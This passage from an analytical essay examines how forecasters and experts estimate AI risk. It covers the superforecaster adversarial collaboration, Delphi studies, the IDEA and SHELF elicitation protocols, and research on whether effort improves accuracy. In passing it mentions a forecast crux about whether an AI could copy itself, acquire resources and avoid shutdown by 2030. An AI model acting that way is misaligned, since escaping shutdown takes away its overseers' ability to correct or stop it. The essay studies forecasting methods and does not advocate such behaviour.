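| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds. Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

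### Why the estimates moved

Three of those six mentioned the response of governments and society to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take the danger seriously. One participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason, and another from 25% to 20%. The third went from 21% to 18% after "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which they had not really included in their original estimate.

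Together these three estimates fell by 38 percentage points. The mean for the eleven concerned participants fell by 4.6 points, or about 51 points in total, so these three people account for roughly three quarters of the fall. Most of the fall came from the person who halved an estimate of 60%. The project had no control group, so nobody knows how much the estimates of eleven similar people would have changed in the same two months just from following the news.

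One of the other three cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, and the third gave no reason. Thinking harder about regulation and learning more about past extinctions are the clearest cases of work changing an estimate, and both lowered it.

The move to "takeover" may not reflect any drop in worry, because the project defined existential catastrophe strictly. Humanity had to go extinct, or spend at least a million years with a population below one million or yearly economic output below $1 trillion. An AI could take permanent control of the world and leave billions of people alive without meeting this definition. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they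 expected from AI takeover.

The definition explains only part of the gap. When the team asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%.

It's also less surprising than it looks that the sceptics hardly changed their estimates. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone who gives a risk of 0.1% can't also see more than a 10% chance of raising her estimate above 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. By the same reasoning, she can see at most a 0.4% chance of raising it to 25%.

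A concerned participant who starts at 25% can consistently assign a higher probability to a large change. She could give up to a 76% chance of falling to 1%, if she expected to become certain of catastrophe otherwise. A sceptic, however, should have expected to finish near her initial 0.1% after 80 hours of good work if that estimate was well founded. She would also have finished near it if she had ignored everything she read, so her final estimate alone can't be used to tell whether she considered the evidence.

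### Testing whether each side understood the other

The team therefore also looked at whether people could explain the opposing view. On the video calls, it asked each person to summarise the other's position. In a survey at the end, it asked both sceptics and concerned participants for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's arguments for its own side with those the other group gave for that side.

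The two groups' lists of arguments match fairly well. Both named the same main arguments for low risk: many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. They also named the same main arguments for high risk, including that AI has progressed quickly and that nobody yet knows how to make sure powerful systems do what people want.

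The team's list of arguments that the concerned group wrote on the sceptics' behalf is missing two of the sceptics' own arguments. These are that there isn't enough evidence that AIs will want to harm people, and that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. The omissions matter because the team traced much of the disagreement to how soon AI will far surpass people and how likely it is to develop goals that lead it to kill them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had also left out an argument from the concerned side, that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

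Leaving out an argument doesn't prove that someone misunderstood it, since each person could name only three. A few of the concerned participants also mentioned related points, such as how long an economy takes to adopt a new technology. The team judged how well the answers matched, and it knew who had written each one. A harder test would be to show sceptics unsigned summaries from both groups and see whether they could tell which ones other sceptics had written.

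Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some complained that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or the facts. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants directly whether the other side had understood them, and accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

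### Ten minutes or an hour

On one question, spending more time appears to have changed the concerned participants' answers. Participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if, by 2030, AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. In their ten-minute forecasts, the concerned participants treated such events as one of the strongest signs of danger. When they spent about an hour on the question, their median estimate was 17%, lower than their average of 28.4% at the start of the project. Some may have reasoned that smaller disasters would push governments to act before a larger one. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

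The extra fifty minutes may not explain the different result, because other things had changed too. The team had made the question more rigorous, and participants had spent more time in the debate. The team had also selected questions for the longer treatment because they looked promising in the ten-minute round. Quick answers from eleven people are noisy, so a question that stands out in one round will usually stand out less in the next, even if nobody thinks any harder. This could easily explain a weaker result, though it's less likely to explain a reversed one.

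People were also poor at predicting what would change their minds. The concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but a few of them then lowered those estimates substantially because policymakers had started to pay attention.

### How much low effort can explain

In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues describe the project as "moderate" evidence that lack of engagement doesn't explain the disagreement. They call the evidence "strong" in their conclusion, but "moderate" fits better.

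The project is evidence against the simplest version of Alexander's criticism, that the sceptics gave low estimates only because they had never met the arguments. If that were true, reading the essays, questioning experts and debating for 80 hours should have raised their estimates noticeably. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical group argued in the comments that the sceptics could well have started low and then gone up by a few percentage points as they found holes in their early thinking.

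But the team had picked people who had already taken part in a tournament about these risks and still gave less than 1%. Anyone easily persuaded by the arguments could have been above 1% by then, and so not been picked. The filter wasn't extreme, since at least half of all the superforecasters were below 1%. Still, a participant pointed out in the same discussion that failing to convince superforecasters chosen because they disagree is much weaker evidence against an argument than failing to convince ones chosen at random.

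Another commenter replied that the tournament had a broader group of superforecasters, and the arguments hadn't moved them either. That is true, but tournament participants also described little discussion and declining effort, so this group may have worked too little on AI. The other project's group worked hard on the question but was narrow. Neither project shows how 80 hours of work would change a typical superforecaster's estimate, let alone that of an AI researcher who answered a survey in 15 minutes.

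The two sides also started with different amounts of prior work. Suppose a safety researcher has already spent 2,000 hours thinking about AI risk, and a superforecaster has spent 50. The 31 hours of a typical concerned participant would add less than 2% to the researcher's total, while 80 hours would more than double the superforecaster's. The project is therefore a better test of whether work changes sceptics' minds than of whether it changes the minds of people already worried. Each side had only eleven people, so each median is one person's answer.

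The pattern of disagreement is another reason to doubt that effort is the main cause. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Carelessness alone would be unlikely to produce such close agreement on some questions and a gap of four centuries on another.

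More hours of debate may also achieve little when people don't trust the other side's reasoning. The concerned group would find it highly informative if several well-known AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said it wouldn't change their estimates at all. The sceptics would learn most from whether other superforecasters had become worried. This is probably because, if people whose judgment they trust changed their minds, that would suggest persuasive new evidence had appeared, rather than because the sceptics planned to follow the crowd.

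Such outcomes are common when opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely abandoned their original theories. Some of these scholars had run new studies together, but the people debating AI had little new evidence to discuss apart from the news about GPT-4 and the reaction to it.

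### Questions resolved by 2025

A reader who can't tell which side argued better can still compare their forecasts with what happened. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold medal standard in July 2025.

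| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given each actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' combined probability for them would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But rapid progress in AI makes all four more likely, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. They are also evidence about how fast AI improves, and someone could have expected all four and still think that extinction is very unlikely.

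The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on some other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

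Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none were statistically significant. Readers therefore can't settle the argument by adopting the estimates of the most accurate forecasters so far.

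This is only weak evidence that skill and risk estimates are unrelated, because the resolved questions weren't a demanding test of AI forecasting skill. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so a forecaster could do well by expecting little to change. Someone with an unusually good understanding of AI could have shown it on only a few of the 38 questions.

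More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In the debate project, one of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, since most of what they disagree about would happen after 2030.

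## Delphi studies and structured elicitation

Participants in a Delphi study usually never meet, and they learn about one another's answers only from anonymous summaries between rounds. In the tournament and the debate project, by contrast, people argued with their opponents directly. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, of the American research institute RAND, described the Delphi method in 1963 as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one and lets anyone change an answer without losing face, but it also hides how hard each person is working.

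### One study, round by round

A team from MIT and the University of Queensland ran the three rounds of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* online in September, October and November 2025. Each expert picked the AI risks they knew about from a list of 24, ranging from toxic content to AI pursuing its own goals. For each risk they picked, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming no new measures against the risk and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were to the risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it.

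Each risk therefore required 38 numbers: 10 for severity, 14 for the actors and 14 for the industries. The average expert claimed knowledge of 8.4 risks, so a full set of answers came to about 320 numbers. At ten seconds each, that would take 53 minutes, not counting time to read definitions or write the optional reasons. The article's main text gives no completion times, so ten seconds could be too high or too low.

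In later rounds, experts saw histograms of the group's ratings, along with other people's anonymized comments. The supplement reproduces one of these displays, with an AI-generated summary above the 12 comments it condenses. The published results don't show whether an expert studied all 12 comments, skimmed the summary, or only glanced at the histogram.

The organisers filled in each expert's earlier answers to save work on a form with 320 boxes. This makes an unchanged answer even more ambiguous than usual, because experts can now leave their answers unchanged by clicking straight through. Survey software could log how long each page stayed open and which comments people expanded.

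Some experts clearly read the feedback, because they answered it. One complained that others were overlooking how often users prod AI systems into producing toxic content. Another cited two earlier comments to argue that the survey hadn't settled whether "harm" meant harm compared with a world without AI. These exchanges don't show how many experts read the feedback, because the team published only three to five comments per risk, chosen partly for being clear and concrete.

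A Delphi study also needs a rule for stopping. Organisers may fix the number of rounds in advance, or continue until answers stop changing or agreement passes a threshold. For vulnerability and responsibility, this team defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with a majority on the median. (The article puts that majority at more than 60%, and its supplement at more than 50%.) The team set no consensus threshold for severity, so its probabilities of catastrophe are those recorded when the third round closed.

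### Why answers converge

Estimates usually move closer together over the rounds of a Delphi study, but this doesn't necessarily mean the group has learned something. Suppose seven experts estimate the chance that AI kills more than a million people within five years. The table shows their first answers and three things that might happen next.

| | Estimates (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
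| First round | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 30 | 2% | 6.9% |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 1.05, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3.5, 6, 16 | 2% | 4.5% |
| The highest and lowest experts quit | 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 | 2% | 3.7% |
| Three experts correct a misreading | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1% | 1.4% |

In the last case, the three most worried experts read a comment, realise they have been estimating the risk for the whole century, and lower their answers to 1%, 2% and 3%. The spread shrinks because they corrected a misunderstanding. But it also shrinks when everyone drifts toward the group, or when the experts with the most unusual views get tired and leave. Drifting partway toward the median can't change the median, because nobody crosses it. A stable median with a shrinking spread is therefore poor evidence that anyone has thought again.

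A panel's estimates may converge between rounds because some people quit, because the reasons persuade them, or because they conform to the group. Better records could separate these explanations. An analyst can remove the effect of people quitting by comparing only the answers of those who completed both rounds. The organisers can separate reasons from conformity by showing a random half of the panel only the group's numbers and the other half the reasons as well. Unlike people who follow the crowd, people who follow a good argument will sometimes move away from the median. The organisers can also ask everyone who revises an answer what changed their mind, although some will invent a respectable reason.

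Fatigue in a Delphi study is hard to recognise because its effect depends on the design of the questionnaire. If the answer box is blank in later rounds, a tired expert may copy the group median and seem to agree with it. If the box already contains her previous answer, she'll probably leave it there and seem confident in it. In both cases, spending less time on each page and writing shorter comments from one round to the next would suggest fatigue.

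Gene Rowe and George Wright ran an experiment of this kind in the 1990s. Some participants simply forecast again, some first saw the group's statistics, and others first saw the group members' reasons. Accuracy improved in all three conditions, so part of the benefit came just from forecasting a second time. It improved most among those who saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less readily than the others, but their changes were more often for the better.

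In Rowe and Wright's 1999 review of earlier experiments, Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size, and many of the experiments asked general-knowledge questions of students, who had few specialist reasons to share. Later work by Fergus Bolger, Wright and colleagues was less encouraging because it found that the majority's position was the strongest influence on who changed their mind. Reasons can only help if some participants write good ones and others read them, and a study with optional comments doesn't ensure that either happens.

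### Who leaves between rounds

*Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) used a Delphi study to decide how researchers should report Delphi studies. The invitation reached 934 people who had published on or with the method. Of these, 91 completed the first round, 69 the second and 56 the third, so 38% of first-round participants had dropped out by the third.

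The team reports who was on the panel in each round, which is more than many studies offer. The mix of countries and disciplines hardly changed. The team also asked panelists whether they answered in a considered or an intuitive way. Only 34% of the first-round panel chose "considered", and about half said it varied. By the third round the "considered" share was 36%, so there is no sign in the panelists' self-descriptions that the careless ones were more likely to leave.

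The average number of Delphi studies that panelists had conducted rose from 9.5 in the first round to 17.6 in the second, but this increase is probably an error. The averages imply a total of about 865 studies for the 91 people in the first round and about 1,214 for the 69 of them who remained in the second. People leaving can't raise the total, so somebody must have given a new answer. A single entry of a little over 500 would account for both the new average and the huge spread reported with it. A reader who looked only at the averages could wrongly conclude that the less experienced panelists had left.

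None of this shows whether the people who left held different views. Rowe and Wright's review cites a 1984 study by Bardecki in which people with more extreme opinions were more likely to drop out, but Bardecki described the study only briefly. If this is common, some of the consensus in Delphi studies comes from dissenters dropping out. As with the tournament, the first-round answers of those who left would show whether their views differed from those of the people who stayed.

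Of the 272 experts in the AI risk study, 58 (21%) didn't complete all three rounds. The sample sizes for each risk match the full 272, which suggests the team kept the last answers of people who left. This would prevent their departure from shifting the results, but the final figures would then mix third-round answers with some that the experts hadn't revisited since September.

Payment may help retain participants. For *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, Quinlan-Davidson, Cleverley and colleagues (2025) paid 40 young Canadians $35 for each of three rounds and retained more than 95% of them. The topic and participants were too different from those of Niederberger's panel for a fair comparison.

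### What authors have to disclose

Researchers have proposed several guidelines for reporting Delphi studies in health research. ACCORD covers consensus methods in biomedicine generally, while CREDES and DELPHISTAR deal specifically with Delphi. CREDES, which Jünger and colleagues published in 2017, began in palliative care and has 16 items. Quinlan-Davidson and colleagues reproduce all 16. Researchers who follow CREDES report how they chose the experts, how many responded in each round, what counted as consensus, and how the group's answers changed between rounds. They should also test their materials in advance, in case the wording pushes experts toward an answer.

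Niederberger and colleagues produced DELPHISTAR, a reporting guideline for Delphi studies. Their panel considered 65 items and kept the 38 that at least 75% of respondents rated as very important. Authors must report how many experts were invited and how many took part in each round, the results of each round, the reason for stopping, and what feedback the experts received.

The panel also considered "Length of time to fill out the questionnaire per round". Only 24 of 69 people (35%) rated it highly, and the panel dropped it in the second round. Reporting how the team handled refusals and dropouts got 41 of 56 votes in the last round, one short of inclusion. The voters run Delphi studies themselves, so they were voting on their own reporting workload.

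| What a reader might want to know | CREDES | DELPHISTAR |
|---|---|---|
| How many experts took part in each round | Yes | Yes |
| How results changed between rounds | Yes | Results for each round |
| What feedback the experts received | In general terms | Yes, in detail |
| How long the experts spent | No | No |
| Whether they read the feedback | No | No |
| Why they revised their answers | No | No |

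An author could therefore follow both guidelines in full without showing whether the panel argued its way to agreement or just clicked through the questionnaire. Authors could report the time panellists spend, since it isn't hard to measure. Niederberger and colleagues told their own panel the average completion time to encourage participation, but their article doesn't report it. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* recommends that authors acknowledge the "considerable amount of time" experts contribute, and stating how much time that was would make the acknowledgement more useful.

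According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, no guideline for reporting Delphi studies has yet been widely adopted, so perhaps few journals enforce either list.

### Protocols that require more work

Other methods of structured elicitation rely less on the expert's goodwill. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes such protocols as standard in high-stakes fields and traces several of them to the same principles as Delphi.

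In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts first answer calibration questions to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, an expert gives a central estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. If an expert's ranges contain the truth for only four questions out of ten, she is almost certainly overconfident, because real 90% ranges would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts. The organisers use the results to decide how much weight to give each expert.

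Scoring experts on calibration questions tests the quality of their answers, so nobody needs to time them. Experts with good judgment do well however quickly they answer. But people may work hard on the questions they know the organisers will score and hurry through the rest. The calibration questions also need to resemble the real ones, and it's difficult to find past events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

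SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, uses a facilitated workshop. The experts review the same evidence and write down their judgments in private before comparing them. After a discussion, they agree on a single distribution that a rational and impartial observer might hold after listening to them. The organisers record the evidence, the private judgments and the argument for the final one on standard forms. Readers can see from these forms why the group chose its final distribution, which neither CREDES nor DELPHISTAR would show. However, everyone has to attend at the same time, and without anonymity a confident speaker can dominate.

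The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") falls between Delphi and SHELF. Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the first two. The group then discusses the answers, mainly to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree, and each makes a second private estimate. The organisers combine these second estimates mathematically.

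None of these protocols specifies how many hours an expert must work. Two studies of AI risk both used IDEA, but one called for a single two-hour meeting and the other for weeks of part-time work.

### From two hours to several weeks

Both studies come from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The first, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), asked cybersecurity experts how much an AI system would help a criminal group to create and deploy malware. The experts received a starting figure of a 25% chance of success without AI. For each of five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty, they then estimated the chance of success if that task were the hardest the AI could do.

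The schedule is unusually explicit. For each task, experts had 7.5 minutes to read the material, make an estimate and write a short reason, then 5 minutes for discussion and 2.5 minutes to revise. That makes 75 minutes for all five tasks, including 50 for individual work. Experts had the same 7.5 minutes to understand what an AI's ability to solve the hardest task would mean, though the fastest human team had taken five and a half hours to solve it.

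The team invited twenty people and eleven accepted. Two of them couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The team also excluded the responses of two experts who had misinterpreted the question, a mistake it confirmed only by talking to them after the workshop. Catching such misreadings is one of the main purposes of the discussion stage in IDEA, but five minutes per task evidently wasn't enough. The remaining experts estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the AI systems of the time, and 40–65% with a system that could solve the hardest tasks.

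The second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), expanded the exercise to a whole ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The scenario has ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, each with five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore faced about 50 estimates, or 200 numbers under the IDEA format, and repeated them all after a workshop led by superforecasters. To reduce the load, the team left out factors that were already at least 85% likely without AI.

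The experts worked in their own time, and the team describes the commitment as "weeks or months". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, puts it at up to a month of part-time work per scenario. It explains that spreading out the two rounds helps prevent fatigue, and that the experts also did simple calibration exercises. Neither description gives the number of hours worked, and a month of part-time work could mean 10 hours or 80.

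Even here there were signs of inattention. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline figure they had been given, although the question was how much AI would add. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. The second expert may have meant it, for instance because they thought some other obstacle limits attackers however good their AI is. The panel had nine experts, so each one's answers made up a ninth of the evidence.

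The team also tested whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A low correlation may mean that an expert was stubborn or didn't consider the others' answers. It may also mean that the expert knew something the rest didn't, and the team accepts that the whole group could be far from the truth.

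People estimated only one of the study's nine scenarios, partly because of the amount of work involved. To cover the others, the team had a language model play five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values. On the scenario that both had estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimated increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human panel's. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. For the other eight scenarios, the only human input to a number may be one person's review.

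### What changed between rounds

| Study | Experts | Rounds | Finished | Time per expert | Change between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 | 3 | 214 | No figure in the main text | No figure in the main text |
| Murray and colleagues, malware pilot | 11 accepted | 2 estimates per task in one workshop | 7 | 75 minutes scheduled for the estimates | No summary with the main results |
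| Murray and colleagues, ransomware scenario | 9 | 2, with a workshop between them | 9 | "Weeks or months" | No summary with the main results |

The last column is the most disappointing, because a second round exists to let people change their answers. Without the first-round figures, nobody can tell whether a month of part-time work and a workshop changed the ransomware estimates by a factor of ten or not at all.

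The gap matters most for the 272 experts, whose figures are the most alarming. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new measures. Even with pragmatic measures, the average was at least 5% for each of the 24 risks. In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or a similar harm to something like democracy or privacy, so these percentages aren't comparable with estimates of extinction risk.

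The published figures may also partly reflect the answer format. An expert with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels of harm might give each level 20, and so report a 20% chance of catastrophe. This would be another case of the pull toward an equal split. If a quarter of the raters did this and the rest answered 0%, the average would be 5%. Because the published figures are means, not medians, a minority of such answers could raise them.

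Experts might have corrected such answers after seeing feedback, but they may have had only one chance to do so. In the supplement, the example of feedback on vulnerability is labelled as from the second and third rounds, and the example on severity as from the third alone. The team has made its data public. If the files include each person's answers by round, an analyst could count the even splits, check how many remained in November, and recalculate the averages without them.

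## Whether more effort makes forecasts more accurate

A Delphi panel can revise its answers for three months without anyone learning whether the last round was more accurate than the first. To test whether effort improves forecasts, researchers need questions whose answers will soon be known, and enough of them to tell skill from luck. They have hundreds from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran between 2011 and 2015. Forecasters had to predict, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by 1 April 2012. The Good Judgment Project, a university research team, won the tournament with thousands of volunteers. Most of today's superforecasters finished in the top 2% in one year of the tournament.

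### The Brier score

The tournament's measure of accuracy was the Brier score. For each possible outcome, take the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Then square the differences and add them up. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, give the example of someone who puts 75% on one of two outcomes, which then happens:

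(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

If the other outcome had happened, the score would have been 1.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

This formula gives people a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes 75% and reports it can expect a score of 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125, or 0.375. If she exaggerates to 90%, she will score 0.02 when the event happens and 1.62 when it doesn't, so she can expect 0.42, which is worse.

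Volunteers chose which questions to answer, so a good average score might only mean that someone had picked easy ones. The researchers therefore compared each score with other people's scores on the same question, and expressed the difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores were spread.

### Time and updating

Mellers and her team followed 743 people who took part in both of the tournament's first two years and made at least 30 forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gives every outcome the same probability. In the second year, the team also recorded deliberation time, meaning how long a person viewed a question before forecasting.

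People who deliberated longer were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.30. If deliberation time and accuracy both follow a bell curve, the slower of two randomly chosen forecasters would be more accurate about 60% of the time. The number of forecasts a person made per question had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy, so under the same assumption, the forecaster who made more per question would be more accurate about 66% of the time. The number of questions a person attempted had no clear link to accuracy.

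The link between time spent and accuracy shrank to 0.13 once the team controlled for updating, intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork. With a link that weak, the slower of two forecasters would be the more accurate one only about 54% of the time, so a longer response time is a weak reason to trust a survey answer more. The link between updating and accuracy hardly changed, at 0.45.

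It's also unclear how long these forecasters deliberated. The article's text gives the average as 3.60 minutes, but a table labels the same figure as seconds, and the team had converted the times to logarithms before averaging them. If 3.6 is the natural logarithm of a number of seconds, the typical forecaster viewed a question for about 37 seconds. On either reading, the study compares quick forecasts with slightly slower ones, so it can't show how an hour of deliberation would affect accuracy.

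Updating looks more useful, but part of its advantage comes from fresher news. The tournament kept scoring a forecast until the forecaster changed it, so someone who said 30% in June and never updated was still scored on that 30% in September. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (*Small steps to accuracy*, 2020) examined updating more closely in 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions over four years. They measured each person's habits on a random half of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. An untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36. The table shows the predicted score when one habit is a standard deviation below or above average.

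| Habit | Below average | Above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 (score 0.39) | 2.8 (score 0.33) |
| Average size of a change | 10 points (score 0.33) | 31 points (score 0.39) |
| Share of entries that repeat the last forecast | 1% (score 0.35) | 37% (score 0.37) |

The best forecasters in the tournament made many small changes to their forecasts. People who updated often were no more accurate than others on their first forecasts, and gained an advantage only as the questions went on. A one-off survey of AI risk collects only first forecasts, so it can't record how often respondents update, which was the tournament's best behavioural sign of accuracy. A standing panel could record this if its organisers asked the same question often enough.

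Forecasters who made small changes, by contrast, tended to have accurate first forecasts. The small changes seem to be a result of skill rather than a technique others could copy, since a person who starts near the right answer has less to correct. Atanasov and his colleagues tested this by recalculating everyone's forecasts with larger or smaller changes. Making the changes 20–30% larger would have improved scores by only 0.3% on average, so people were already changing their forecasts by about the right amount.

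People who came back to a question and entered the same number again (last row of the table) were slightly less accurate, but the difference was no longer clear once the team controlled for intelligence and knowledge.

### What good explanations contain

Written rationales can also show some of the work behind a forecast. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to score the first rationale each person wrote on each question. They began with 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, who had written 27,507 rationales averaging 73 words. They measured accuracy by how much a person's forecasts beat a computer-generated consensus for the same question on the same day.

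Forecasters who wrote more were a little more accurate, with a correlation of 0.12. Two features of what they wrote predicted accuracy better. One, with a correlation of 0.18, was using a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often something happens. For example, when asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile, one forecaster speculated that its leader seeks attention when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. Only the launch date could help someone estimate a rate. The other feature, with a correlation of 0.20, was dialectical complexity, which means weighing considerations on opposing sides.

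The same team found stronger correlations with accuracy in data from the Good Judgment Project, at 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. In the project's last year, forecasters also ticked a box when they thought they had used a comparison class. The ticks correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, less than half the correlation for the software's scores of the same people. Asking forecasters how they reasoned is evidently less informative than analyzing what they wrote.

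These measures aren't independent of length, because a longer rationale has more room for comparison classes and counterarguments. The project's experiments give a better idea of how much length improves accuracy. The organisers had randomly assigned people to training, to teams, or to process accountability, which meant the organisers would judge them on how well their rationales followed the training's guidelines. Karvetski and colleagues estimated how much each condition added to rationale length and to accuracy.

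| Condition | Extra words per rationale | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Process accountability | 21 | 0.04 |
| Training | 16 | 0.09 |
| Working in a team | 9 | 0.18 |

The more extra words a group wrote, the less its accuracy improved. People who expected someone to grade their reasoning wrote the most extra words, and team members wrote the fewest. An organiser who offers prizes for good rationales may get longer ones without getting much better forecasts.

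### Able people also work longer

Almost all the correlations so far are weak evidence that effort improves accuracy, because people chose for themselves how much to deliberate or update. Intelligent people who enjoy world politics probably forecast well and also spend longer forecasting. In an invented example, enthusiasts take four minutes per question and score 0.25, while casual participants take two minutes and score 0.35 (lower is better). Slower people are more accurate across the whole sample, but an extra minute makes no difference within either group, so forcing the casual participants to take four minutes would leave them at 0.35.

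The 2015 study contains a small sign of this problem. Before the tournament, participants took a test of completing visual patterns. Those who spent longer on it later made slightly more accurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.12, although the test can't have taught them anything about forecasting topics such as North Korea. Some people are more patient or conscientious in everything they do. Mellers and colleagues also point out that influence can run in both directions, because knowledge may make forecasting more enjoyable, and people who get absorbed in forecasting pick up knowledge.

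Superforecasters are the extreme case, making 7.8 forecasts per question in the tournament's second year, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. But the project had also selected them for accuracy, put them in teams together and given them a flattering title. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) attributes their success to ability, skill, motivation and a stimulating environment, all reinforcing one another. Their record therefore doesn't show how much of that success came from hard work.

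### Training and teams

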